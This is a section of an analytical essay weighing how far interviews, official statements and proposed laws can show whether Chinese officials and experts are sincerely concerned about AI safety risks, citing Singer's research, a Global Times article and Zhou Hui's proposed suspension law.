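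### How much interviews and statements can settle

Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents. They judged that the experts were genuinely concerned and that the government mainly wanted to participate. Interviews are better evidence of who proposed what than of motives, because few people would tell a foreign researcher that they took up AI safety for travel or prestige. Singer also convenes unofficial US–China dialogues on AI, which gives him unusually good access but also a reason to believe that such contact matters. No official has publicly explained why the government backed CnAISDA.

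Public statements have a different weakness. On 14 September 2026, the foreign ministry criticised the American appeals. The same day, the Global Times published an article by Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, in which experts made much the same case. The experts may have meant every word, but because their view matched the ministry's, a reader cannot tell whether they spoke from conviction or loyalty.

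Gao's 2021 paper is slightly better evidence of his own beliefs than a similar paper would be today, because at the time he had no official line on runaway AGI to repeat. Since Xi spoke of loss of control in July 2026, any ambitious official has had a reason to use the phrase.

Decisions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence of concern than words. In AI Frontiers, Singer and his coauthors look for a shift from speaking about frontier risks to reducing them. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let the State Council suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. If the State Council used that power against a leading Chinese company, its concern would be hard to dismiss as diplomacy. But Zhou also recommends regulation as a way for China to gain influence over global rules, so even a strict law could have more than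 one motive.
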